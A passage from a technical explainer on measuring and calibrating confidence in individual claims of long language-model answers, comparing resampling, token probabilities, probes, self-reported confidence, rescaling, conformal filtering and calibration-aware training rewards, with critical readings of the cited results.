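If four answers are "Lyme Regis" and one is "London", the entropy H is 0.50. It would be 0 if all five agreed and 1.61 if all five differed, so lower entropy is treated as higher confidence.

The versions that Bouchard and colleagues tested compare the new answers only with each other, so a claim can score well even when most of the answers contradict it. In the example, the claim is London and four of the five answers are Lyme Regis, but the score is still fairly high because the answers mostly agree.

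Atomic claims are also hard to turn into good questions. Bouchard and colleagues discuss the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, since she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so varied answers wouldn't indicate an error. "Who worked as an actor?" has thousands of right answers, and "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" contains the answer. The original sentence, which lists all five professions, works better because "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" has one complete answer. Smaller claims are easier to label but can contain too little for a good question. Farquhar and colleagues used larger units, each containing several atomic claims, and got better results than Bouchard and colleagues did with atomic claims.

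IUQ does compare the answers with the claim. For each claim, the model writes up to three questions and answers each one three times in a fresh session. It then estimates how far the answers contradict that claim and the earlier claims in the text. The method combines this contradiction score with the share of resampled answers that entail the claim, and a contradiction also affects the scores of later claims. As printed, the formula multiplies the share by the accumulated contradiction. It would therefore give zero both to a claim that every resampled answer entails and nothing contradicts, and to a claim that no resampled answer entails. The working code presumably does something else.

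Fan and colleagues tested IUQ on six models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, with 50 biographical subjects and 50 subjects from LongFact. Its average AUROC was 0.864 on the biographies and 0.740 on LongFact, compared with 0.833 and 0.723 for the share of supporting answers alone. With so few subjects, these gains may not be reliable. IUQ also used about 47% more tokens than the graph method. A score based only on the token probabilities of the short answers to the questions reached 0.705 and 0.600. Separate questions seem to add a little to resampling but can't replace it.

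### A comparison on five models

Bouchard and colleagues compared these methods on the same answers, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, all from 2024 or 2025. Only the two Gemini models reason at length by default. The prompts asked for 500 biographies and 400 texts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, and each model wrote ten more answers to every prompt. The texts averaged about 25 claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each claim by comparing it with the subject's Wikipedia article, and GPT-4o agreed with 89% to 92% of the labels in a sample.

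The table gives the range across the five models. "Stated confidence" means the model chose one of six phrases, from "no chance" to "almost certain".

| Method | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography | ECE, biographies | ECE, science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-response entailment | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.14–0.17 |
| Closeness centrality | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.09–0.21 | 0.12–0.21 |
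| PageRank centrality | 0.69–0.77 | 0.66–0.72 | 0.63–0.78 | 0.67–0.73 |
| Questions (non-contradiction) | 0.62–0.65 | 0.55–0.59 | 0.17–0.29 | 0.22–0.27 |
| Stated confidence | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.09–0.23 | 0.06–0.28 |

The best method in each combination of model and dataset had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80. Using questions gave AUROCs below 0.6 on science and geography and only slightly above 0.6 on biographies. Calibration errors were rarely below 0.1, so a reader can't interpret any of these scores directly as a probability.

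PageRank can rank claims fairly well and still be badly calibrated. On Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, its AUROC was 0.77 but its ECE was 0.71. PageRank values add up to 1 over the whole graph, so when the graph has dozens of claims, each gets a value close to zero. The calibration error is then roughly the share of claims that are correct, which was 0.72 here.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. With ten new answers and 25 claims, claim-response entailment takes about 11 additional model calls and 250 comparisons by the NLI model. The graph method takes about 31 calls and 750 comparisons, and asking one question per claim takes about 176 calls. Going from one new answer to three raised the AUROC of claim-response scoring by about 0.05 to 0.07, but going beyond five added less than 0.01. Five new answers with plain entailment are therefore a sensible default, as Bouchard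 and colleagues also recommend.

Scoring whole sentences instead of claims takes less computation but is less accurate. The best sentence-level AUROC was 0.72. Between a third and a little over half of the sentences in the biographies were entirely correct.

These AUROC values compare claims across different answers, so the scores may do well partly by separating well-known subjects from obscure ones. Two results support this. The scores ranked claims better for the biographies, which cover people of varying fame, than for the science and geography topics, which have some of the longest Wikipedia articles in their categories. An answer's average entailment score also tracked its accuracy much better for biographies (correlations of 0.56 to 0.73) than for science and geography (0.09 to 0.50). The scores may therefore rank claims within a single answer less well than an AUROC of 0.80 suggests,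 which would fit the low within-answer values that Amit and colleagues found.

Even so, the scores can make a text more accurate. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 0.72 to about 0.90. For every 100 claims, the filter removes about 23 of the 28 false ones, but also about 27 of the 72 true ones. A language model then rewrites the remaining claims as a new text. Bouchard and colleagues warn that this text sounds more certain than the original and no longer shows readers where the doubts were, so their software also returns the original answer with a score for every claim.

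They also tested whether a threshold chosen on one dataset works on the other, using Llama 4 Maverick and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For claim-response entailment, transferred thresholds scored 0.81 on biographies and 0.83 on science and geography, compared with 0.84 for thresholds chosen on the same dataset. They conclude that thresholds transfer well, but the test provides little evidence about whether a threshold that filters out errors would transfer. Llama's claims were 69% and 73% accurate on the two datasets, so accepting every claim would have given an F1 of about 0.81 and 0.85.

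### Token probabilities

Resampling multiplies the computation needed for an answer, whereas token probabilities are already computed as the model generates it. A *token* is a word or part of a word, and a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To score a claim, a system finds the tokens in the answer that express it and combines their probabilities, for example by multiplying them or by using the point where the model's choice was most uncertain.

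A token can have a low probability for reasons unrelated to truth. Suppose that after "She died in", the model gives "Lyme" a probability of 0.45, "London" 0.30, "1847" 0.15 and "poverty" 0.10. "London" has only 0.30, but "1847" and "poverty" don't compete with it, because they would begin claims about something else. *Claim-conditioned probability*, which Fadeeva and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves such alternatives out. An NLI model sorts the likely alternatives at each token into those that keep the meaning, those that contradict it and those that change the subject. The score at that token is

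P(same meaning) / (P(same meaning) + P(contradicting meaning)),

which for "London" is 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40. If the model could have written "passed away" for "died", the two count as the same meaning, and the choice between them doesn't lower the score. Multiplying the values over all tokens of the claim gives its confidence.

With this method, each token's probability still depends on the text before it. If the biography has already said that Anning moved to London in old age, "London" becomes a likely place of death, whether or not the move happened. Unlike token probabilities from a single text, resampling gives the model a chance to write a biography without the move.

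Token probabilities did much worse than resampling in tests by Fan and colleagues. On the five models whose probabilities were accessible, claim-conditioned probability had an average AUROC of 0.65 on biographies and 0.53 on LongFact. Scoring each claim by the share of resampled answers that supported it gave averages of 0.85 and 0.73 on the same models. The usefulness of token probabilities also varies between models. Bouchard and colleagues compared the average token probability of a whole biography with its accuracy and found correlations of 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but only 0.03 for both Gemini models. The service they used for Llama 4 Maverick didn't return token probabilities.

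### Classifiers on internal states

While a model writes, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers for every token, called the *hidden state*. It also computes *attention weights*, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. A small classifier can learn from labelled examples which patterns in the hidden states and attention weights accompany false claims.

In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) call their classifier an uncertainty head. For each token, the head takes as input the attention weights from that token to the few just before it, in all layers, and the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. It marks which tokens belong to the claim, processes the whole text with a small transformer of about 10 million parameters, averages the results over the claim's tokens and outputs the probability that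 the claim is false. The language model stays unchanged, and scoring adds about 5% to its running time.

For training data, the researchers had each model write biographies, then used GPT-4o to split them into claims and label each claim. Labelling the texts for 3,300 prompts cost about $100. They measured success by PR-AUC, which summarises precision and recall in finding false claims. Random guessing gets a score equal to the share of claims that are false. On biographies by Mistral 7B, guessing scored 0.29, claim-conditioned probability 0.50 and the uncertainty head 0.66. On seven topics absent from the training data, such as films, inventions and landmarks, the head scored 0.34 to 0.56 and beat claim-conditioned probability on all seven. A head for Gemma 2 9B, trained only on English biographies, also beat the methods that need no training on Russian, Chinese and German biographies.

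Attention weights were more useful than hidden states. On held-out biographies, the head scored 0.64 with attention weights and token probabilities, and 0.58 with hidden states alone. With hidden states, it began to overfit after one to three passes through the data. Shelmanov and colleagues suggest that hidden states contain a lot of topic information, which a classifier can memorise.

The results are reported as PR-AUC, which measures ranking, so they don't show whether a head's score of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% probability. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test claims, apparently from its own knowledge without a source, so a head could score well partly by learning which claims GPT-4o tends to reject. The comparison also left out resampling, so it doesn't show whether the heads, which take less compute, work as well.

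A related approach flags errors as the model writes, without first splitting the text into claims. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trains probes that score every token for whether it belongs to an invented entity, such as a person, a product or a court case. The simplest is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. Other probes use LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights in the model. The linear probes far outperformed uncertainty-based methods on LongFact and on HealthBench, a set of medical prompts, and the LoRA probes did better still. The method works on models with up to 70 billion parameters. Although trained only on entities, the probes also detected wrong answers to mathematical problems.

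Entities are convenient because they have clear boundaries in the text, although the method's own example of a legal text shows that it can be hard to say where one ends. Many false claims also contain no invented name. Anning and the Geological Society of London both existed, but the claim that the society elected her a fellow is wrong about the relation between them. A probe might still react to the claim, but its training labels don't directly target that kind of error.

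All such classifiers need access to the network's internal numbers, which companies rarely provide for commercial models. They also need retraining for each language model, and Shelmanov and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers work best on the kind of text used in training.

### Asking the model for a confidence

With *verbalised confidence*, the system shows the model a claim and asks how likely it is to be correct. This needs little computation and no access to the model's internals. Kadavath and colleagues' P(True) is similar but requires token probabilities.

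In the comparison by Bouchard and colleagues, stated confidence did worse than claim-response entailment for every model and dataset. Its calibration also varied widely between models. On science and geography, its ECE was 0.06 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A user who knew only the method's average error couldn't predict which of these values a new model would be closer to.

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* compared resampling with a rating from 0 to 10 and two versions of P(True), one with only the claim and one that added the surrounding text or the original prompt. For Llama 3 8B on biographies, resampling (the share of answers that supported the claim) had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.75 for both versions of P(True) and 0.71 for the rating. On WildHallu, whose topics come from real chatbot conversations, P(True) with context was slightly ahead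 of resampling, at 0.84 against 0.82. On LongFact, the rating had a lower calibration error than resampling (0.035 against 0.085) but was much worse at ranking claims (AUROC of 0.67 against 0.77). A model could produce this pattern by giving almost every claim the same high rating on a dataset where most claims are true.

Larger models rated their claims more accurately. On biographies, the rating's calibration error fell from 0.27 for Llama 3 8B to 0.11 for Llama 3 70B, and from 0.42 for Qwen2 7B to 0.11 for Qwen2 72B. The ratings' ranking of claims improved less. The resampling score was about equally good at all sizes. These models were from 2024, and the trend suggests that self-report could be more competitive in newer and larger ones, even without training them to state their confidence.

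### Combining scores

The errors of resampling and self-report only partly overlap. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, scores from the same method correlated more strongly with each other than with scores from the other method. Combining two self-report scores didn't improve results, but combining the self-reported rating with the share of resampled answers that supported the claim did.

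The simplest combination is a weighted average. If A is one confidence and B the other, it is C = αA + (1 − α)B. The best results came from two variants that lower the confidence when the scores disagree. One of them changes the weight to α + γ(B − A), where γ is a small constant such as 0.1. Multiplying this out gives

C′ = C − γ(A − B)²,

so the change of weight is just a penalty that grows with the square of the disagreement. Suppose that one in five new answers supports a claim but the model rates it 9 out of 10. With equal weights, the average is 0.55 and the penalty 0.1 × 0.7² = 0.049, which leaves about 0.50.

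| Score for Llama 3 8B | ECE, biographies | AUROC, biographies | ECE, WildHallu | AUROC, WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of supporting answers | 0.100 | 0.831 | 0.111 | 0.820 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 0.268 | 0.711 | 0.053 | 0.798 |
| Weighted average | 0.109 | 0.844 | 0.051 | 0.870 |
| Average with penalty | 0.041 | 0.852 | 0.043 | 0.883 |

Ranking improves modestly on biographies and more on WildHallu, where the two scores were about equally good. Most of this improvement comes from averaging. The penalty mainly improves calibration on biographies, where lowering the score of every disputed claim corrects some of the overconfidence. The researchers tuned the weights on separate labelled data, which the two original scores didn't use, so part of the drop in calibration error comes from this tuning.

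### Errors that come back every time

With all these methods, a falsehood that the model has learned and repeats consistently looks certain. If all five new biographies had said that the Geological Society elected Anning a fellow, the claim would have had a share and a closeness of 1. Its token probabilities would probably have been high too, and the model would have rated it as true. Asking about the claim separately helps when the error depends on the surrounding text, as with the invented profession, but not when the model gives the same wrong answer again. Classifiers learn from labelled errors, so they might pick up other signs, but Shelmanov and colleagues say that their classifier heads can't solve the problem when the model has learned misinformation in training.

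Such errors limit how well resampling can rank claims. Suppose that every correct claim comes back in all the new answers, and so does a share r of the false ones, while the remaining false claims come back less often. A correct claim then ties with a false one in a share r of all pairs and wins the rest, so

AUROC = 1 − r/2.

If 40% of the errors are stable, the AUROC is 0.80 no matter how many answers the system samples. This may be one reason the gains stop after about five answers. Rescaling with labelled examples can lower the confidence of claims that appear in every sample, but it can't separate the false ones from the true ones.

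## Turning scores into probabilities and guarantees

Few of the raw scores in the previous section can serve directly as probabilities. A developer who has labelled claims can use them to convert scores into probabilities (*post-hoc calibration*). With labelled answers, the developer can also choose a score below which claims are removed, to limit how often a filtered answer still contains an error. Neither approach changes the language model.

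### Rescaling the scores

Two common methods work on the log-odds of a score, logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)). They adjust the log-odds and turn the result back into a probability with the logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)):

temperature scaling: c′ = σ(logit(c) / T)

Platt scaling: c′ = σ(a · logit(c) + b)

The developer picks the T, or the a and b, that best fit the labelled claims. Temperature scaling of right-or-wrong predictions is Platt scaling without the constant b (Liu and Wu, 2024, *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*). A T above 1 pulls every confidence towards 0.5 and a T below 1 pushes it away, but no T can move a confidence across 0.5. *Histogram binning* uses bins instead of a formula. It sorts the claims into bins by score and replaces each score with the share of labelled claims in that bin that are correct.

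The overconfident method in the first section gave 0.99 to six safe claims, which are right 95% of the time, and 0.90 to four doubtful ones, which are right 45% of the time. The three corrections have very different effects on it:

| Correction | Safe / doubtful | ECE | Expected Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 / 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| Temperature scaling, T = 2.45 | 0.87 / 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
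| Platt scaling, a = 1.31, b = −3.08 | 0.95 / 0.45 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Ten equal-width bins | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.50 |

Temperature scaling can't bring the doubtful claims below 0.5, so its best fit is a compromise between the two groups. Platt scaling recovers the true probabilities exactly here because there are only two different scores. Binning puts all ten claims in the top bin and gives them the same confidence. Twenty bins would have separated the two groups, but narrower bins contain fewer labelled claims, so their averages are less reliable.

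None of the corrections improves the AUROC. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive a are strictly increasing functions, so they keep the order of every pair of claims, including pairs within one answer. Binning can change the order, but mostly by creating ties, since it gives every claim in a bin the same probability.

### A test on short questions

*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-stage system that includes post-hoc calibration. The model answers a question, optionally several times. GPT-4o-mini splits the answer into claims of at most 15 words. A verifier, such as a second language model, assesses each claim, and the system converts the assessment into a score from 0 to 1. Temperature or Platt scaling then adjusts the claim scores, which the system can average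 into a score for the whole answer.

Each claim's confidence score comes from a phrase between "very low" and "very high" for GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and from the claim's token probabilities for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The system can combine this score with the share of resampled answers that contain the claim, using a weight tuned for each model. The test questions came from TriviaQA and from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions and false premises.

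The table shows part of the TriviaQA results. The baseline is the probability the model gave to its whole answer after seeing worked examples ("few-shot"), except for DeepSeek-R1, where it is the model's stated confidence. Abbasli and colleagues report no GPT-4 results for their own method.

| Model | ECE, baseline | ECE, claim method | Brier, baseline | Brier, claim method | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, claim method |
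|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.046 | 0.200 | 0.286 | 0.357 | 0.532 | 0.549 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.044 | 0.123 | 0.265 | 0.358 | 0.621 | 0.619 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.310 | 0.126 | 0.508 | 0.198 | 0.547 | 0.621 |
| GPT-4o | 0.090 | 0.006 | 0.163 | 0.208 | 0.765 | 0.623 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.067 | 0.087 | 0.162 | 0.158 | 0.594 | 0.618 |

On TriviaQA, the method from Abbasli and colleagues has a substantially lower calibration error than the few-shot baseline for Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o. For Llama, its error is more than four times the baseline's, and for Mistral almost three times. Abbasli and colleagues report these figures but say the error is substantially lower for every model.

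The GPT-4o result is also weaker than its near-perfect ECE of 0.006 suggests, because the AUROC fell from 0.765 to 0.623 and the Brier score got worse. The scores moved towards the 0.75 in the first section, which is calibrated but uninformative. The comparison may not be quite fair, because the baseline scores whole answers and the paper doesn't make clear whether the method's figures are for claims or for averaged answers.

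Simple rescaling had mixed results too. Temperature scaling cut Qwen2.5's error from 0.310 to 0.044, but Platt scaling raised GPT-4o's from 0.090 to 0.232. Qwen2.5's AUROC also dropped from 0.547 to 0.417 after Platt scaling. An increasing function can't lower AUROC, so the before and after figures may come from different sets of answers.

On TruthfulQA, the claim method had an ECE of 0.412 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.118 for temperature scaling. Abbasli and colleagues attribute this to the model confidently repeating falsehoods, a stable error that resampling also fails to detect. Other figures in the same table don't fit that explanation. The method's error rate averaged over all thresholds is 0.002, which would mean that almost every answer was labeled "correct". If so, GPT-4o's confidence was too low, and the test can't show how the method handles false claims. A separate procedure in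 which one model cross-examines another had an ECE of 0.112.

The questions in both datasets are short. The answers contained about three to six claims each, compared with an average of about 25 in the texts that Bouchard and colleagues studied. The results are therefore weak evidence about long answers.

### Calibration within groups

A rescaling that is right on average can be wrong for some kinds of subject. Liu and Wu had Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B write biographies of 8,541 people who appear in Google search questions and their answers. They then grouped these people by attributes from the Wikidata database, such as sex, into 77 overlapping groups.

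When each claim's score was the share of resampled answers that supported it, Platt scaling reduced Llama's average squared gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.323 to 0.00022. In the worst group, the squared gap after scaling was 0.058, about 263 times the overall figure. Taking square roots gives a typical gap of about 0.015 overall and 0.24 in the worst group, where a confidence of 0.8 could correspond to an accuracy near 0.56 or near 1.

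*Multicalibration* requires the scores to be calibrated within every listed group as well as overall. One approach adds a constant to the Platt formula for each group a claim belongs to. Liu and Wu fitted these constants together with the other parameters, and the typical gap in the worst group fell to 0.08. The worst of 77 groups will always look bad partly by chance, but both methods were tested on the same groups, so chance can't explain most of the difference. Another method, which repeatedly corrects whichever combination of group and score has the largest error, also helped.

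Group information improved the overall Brier score slightly, from 0.152 to 0.143, probably because it helps predict which people a model knows about. It doesn't help find the false claim in a biography, because the groups describe the person. Every claim in the biography gets the same constants, so the claims stay in the same order.

### A threshold with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* uses labelled examples to set a limit on the error rate for similar data. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) adapts it into *conformal factuality*, a method that removes doubtful claims until the remaining text has a chosen probability, such as 90%, of being entirely correct.

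Suppose a developer has 99 answers in which every claim has a score and a label. For each answer, the developer records the lowest threshold that would have removed every false claim. If the two false claims in the Anning biography score 0.10 and 0.21, the threshold is 0.21, because only claims that score above the threshold are kept. This threshold would also remove a true claim that scored 0.20. An answer with no false claims gets the lowest possible threshold.

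The developer then sorts the 99 thresholds. For an error rate α and n labelled answers, the rule is to take the one in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

counting from the smallest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With α = 0.1 and n = 99, that is the 90th smallest. If its value is 0.70, the system removes every claim in a new answer that scores 0.70 or less and joins the remaining claims into a text.

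The proof takes only a few lines. The new answer also has a threshold that would remove all its false claims, although nobody knows it yet. If the new answer is of the same kind as the 99 labelled ones, its threshold is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the thresholds. In 90 of those 100 cases it is no higher than the 90th smallest of the labelled ones, so the filter removes every false claim. Therefore

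Pr(every retained claim is true) ≥ 1 − α.

This guarantee holds even if the scores are uncalibrated or random, but with random scores the filter would remove far more true claims. With n labelled answers, α can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so a 90% guarantee needs at least nine labelled answers and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99.

### What the 90% refers to

The 90% is an average over similar questions and over the possible sets of labelled answers. It isn't the probability that a particular claim is true or that a particular answer is free of errors. Suppose half of the questions are about famous people and half about obscure ones, and that 2% of the filtered answers about famous people contain an error, compared with 18% of those about obscure people. The average is 10%, so the guarantee holds exactly, even though someone reading about an obscure person faces an 18% risk of error.

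A threshold's true success rate also depends on which labelled answers were used to set it. With 99 labelled answers, the rate averages 90% across possible sets, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so one developer's threshold might deliver 87% and another's 93%. Mohri and Hashimoto had only 50 labelled answers per dataset and used half of them to set the threshold. Their measured success rates had a standard deviation of about 9 points, partly because they tested on only 25 answers.

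The labels also define what the guarantee counts as correct, so the verifier's mistakes carry over to it. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims by hand and counted subjective claims as correct. The proof also assumes that joining the remaining claims into a text neither adds nor removes anything, but a language model may not always manage this.

### How much text disappears

Even with perfect confidences, a filter would have to remove many claims from a long answer. If each claim is right with probability 0.95 and errors are independent, two claims are both right about 90% of the time and three are all right about 86% of the time. A 90% guarantee that every remaining claim is right would therefore leave about two of the six safe claims in the ten-claim example. If errors tend to occur together, the filter can keep more.

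If more than 10% of the labelled answers contain a false claim that every resampled answer repeats, the threshold for a 90% guarantee rises to the maximum score and the filter removes every claim. Mohri and Hashimoto avoided this by using GPT-4's stated confidence to break ties between claims that were repeated equally often, but that helps only if the stated confidence is lower for the false claims.

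They tested the method on GPT-4, using biographies, questions typed into Google and mathematics problems. About a quarter of the original biographies were free of false claims, and removing about half of all claims raised this to about 80%. For the Google questions, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points, from 75–78%. For mathematics, removing a tenth had a similar effect.

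The filtered texts can contain very little detail. GPT-4's biography of Zamfir Ralli-Arbore covered his party, his campaigns and his work as a historian. Filtering left only the claims that he was a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia who was born in 1848 and died in 1933.

The method removes more claims when the target is stricter or the model is weaker. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, applied it to medical answers by GPT-3.5 Turbo. At a 90% guarantee, an average of 24% of the claims remained. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that strict targets often produced empty answers, even though the models had a reference text. The usual measure counts an empty answer as a success because it contains no false claims, so they recommend also reporting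 how many answers still contain at least one claim, and how many of those are fully correct.

### Guarantees that adapt to the question

A single threshold can hide large differences between questions, so several methods let it vary. Cherian and colleagues predict the threshold from features of the question and answer using *quantile regression*, which estimates a chosen percentile instead of an average. The guarantee then holds within each group the developer lists in advance, such as questions on one medical topic. No method can give a useful guarantee for every individual question without strong assumptions about the data.

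They tested this on GPT-3.5 biographies, sorted by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. With a single threshold, the success rate was lower for less popular subjects, which the model had probably seen less often in training. The adaptive threshold made the rates about equal by keeping more claims about popular subjects and fewer about less popular ones. Because the scores were only weakly related to truth in this dataset, the filter allowed up to three false claims per biography.

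Cherian and colleagues also let the guaranteed probability vary. For each question, their system estimates how low the probability must be to keep at least 70% of the claims, then reports that probability to the reader. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept nearly all of it. Across the medical questions, the reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the observed success rates well. They are useful confidence scores for whole answers, but a 63% guarantee means that more than a third of such answers contain at least one error. The observed success rates also depend on labels from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which compared the claims with reference answers, many of them written by language models.

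*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require the developer to list groups. A small neural network predicts a suitable threshold from a numerical representation of the prompt, and the system divides each claim's uncertainty score by this prediction before applying a common threshold. In a test on Mistral 7B, a single threshold was too strict for texts about inventions and too lenient for texts about landmarks, while the adaptive version came close to the target for both. The method needs more labelled data, because one part trains the network and another sets the threshold. Rubashevskii and colleagues generated 300 texts for each of eight categories.

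Liu and Wu tried group-specific thresholds on their biography data. Ordinary conformal methods met the overall target almost exactly but missed it by up to 10 percentage points in the average group. Using group information reduced these errors, but by less than it had reduced calibration errors.

Adaptive thresholds change how many claims are removed from each answer, but the lowest-scoring claims are still removed first. All of these methods are therefore limited by the scores' poor ranking of claims within an answer.

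### When the new questions are different

The proof requires new answers to resemble the labelled ones. Changing the language model, the claim extractor or the kind of question can break this condition. Chen and colleagues tested a change of model by setting thresholds with claims written by GPT-4 and then filtering answers by smaller open models. The share of fully correct answers fell below the target in several settings, most clearly on mathematics. Some scoring methods met the target with one model but not with another, and those that met it removed many more true claims.

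In a second test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible falsehoods, and the success rate dropped sharply. Adding enough falsehoods to the labelled data restored it, but the thresholds became so strict that many more answers ended up empty. If the labelled data contained too few falsehoods, the filter still missed its target, and in practice a developer wouldn't know how many to add.

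Cherian and colleagues can extend their guarantee to shifts that the developer specifies in advance, such as a change in the mix of topics. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) also addresses changes of domain. Both approaches still require some knowledge of how the new questions will differ.

### Keeping more of the answer

A better score allows a lower threshold. Cherian and colleagues combined four existing scores, including the share of supporting resampled answers and the model's own rating, and chose the weights that kept the most claims while meeting the guarantee. On the medical questions, this raised the share of claims kept from 24% to 39% at the same 90% level. Unlike the adaptive thresholds, a new combination of scores can change how claims rank within an answer.

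When a reference text is available, each claim can be scored by comparing it with that text. Chen and colleagues found that small entailment models did this at least as well as large language models asked for a confidence, with less than a hundredth of the computation. Even with these scores, few true claims were kept under the strictest targets.

Deleting claims one at a time can also remove information that other claims depend on. A sentence about why a treatment works makes little sense if the filter has removed the name of the treatment. Some methods record which claims depend on others, which matters most for reasoning steps. Others have a language model repair the filtered text, but this can introduce new false claims. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) proposes to avoid filtering. Its method uses labelled data to adjust the distribution from which the model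 samples, so that whole answers are more likely to come from a region of high confidence. These answers can be complete and coherent from the start.

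## Training a model to state a confidence for each claim

Rescaling and filtering can only use the scores a language model already provides. Several research groups have instead trained models to produce trustworthy confidences along with their text. This training has to counteract the effect of the usual training methods, which tend to make models sound certain.

### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

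Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. *Post-training* then turns this *base model* into one that answers questions, often through *reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

A typical grader gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points more on average than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers only as right or wrong, and the tenth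 gives at most partial credit for "I don't know". In one of their examples, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday, although the prompt told it to answer only if it knew.

They propose stating a *confidence target* t in each test question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of

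p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula). A guess with a 45% chance of being right would lose 1.2 points on average, while an answer with a 95% chance would gain 0.8.

Kalai and colleagues count a long answer as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they note that considering the number of errors would be natural. The incentive to guess is just as strong when a grader counts claims. If each supported claim earns a point and false claims lose none, the model raises its expected score by adding every detail that might be true.

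### Facts that appear only once

Even without such graders, a base model would invent some facts. Kalai and Vempala proved this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from other information.

Suppose that a fifth of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthdays appear only once. By a standard statistical estimate, about a fifth of further statements from the same source would then be about birthdays that the training data doesn't contain. A model that only repeated its training data would make no errors, but it would be a poor predictor of new text, because it would give those unseen statements no probability. A good predictor reserves about 20% of its probability for them. Since it can't know the dates, nearly all the unseen birthdays it generates will be wrong. In simplified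 form, the result is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small terms.

The small terms shrink as the training data grows and as plausible false statements outnumber true ones. The proof assumes that the training data contains no errors, that each document contains at most one such fact, and that the model writes without a prompt. Kalai and colleagues later extended the proof to cover prompts and "I don't know" answers.

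"Miscalibration" here means a mismatch between how often the model generates statements and how often they occur in natural text, which is different from miscalibration of stated confidences. A model could generate a birthday at random and give it a confidence of 1/365, and that confidence would be perfectly calibrated. The proof therefore does not rule out training a model to state accurate confidences.

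The proof also does not mean that every model must invent facts. Post-training can make a model say "I don't know", though the model then predicts text less faithfully. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that uses a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and declines all other questions. The proof does not explain errors in arithmetic or in facts that appear many times in the training data, which can have other causes. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the proof's framework defines a fact as a statement that can occur in the source of the training documents, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement absent from Wikipedia would count as a hallucination.

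### A reward for accurate confidence

To make the stated confidence matter in training, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer and a confidence q, and use the reward

R = Y − (q − Y)²,

where Y is again 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The subtracted term is the Brier score of that one answer. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is

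p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the confidence, and it is zero when q = p, so the average reward is highest when the model states the true probability. For an answer with a 45% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.20 if the model states a confidence of 0.45 and −0.09 if it states 0.99. When the confidence is accurate, the average reward is p², so choosing the answer most likely to be right also increases the reward.

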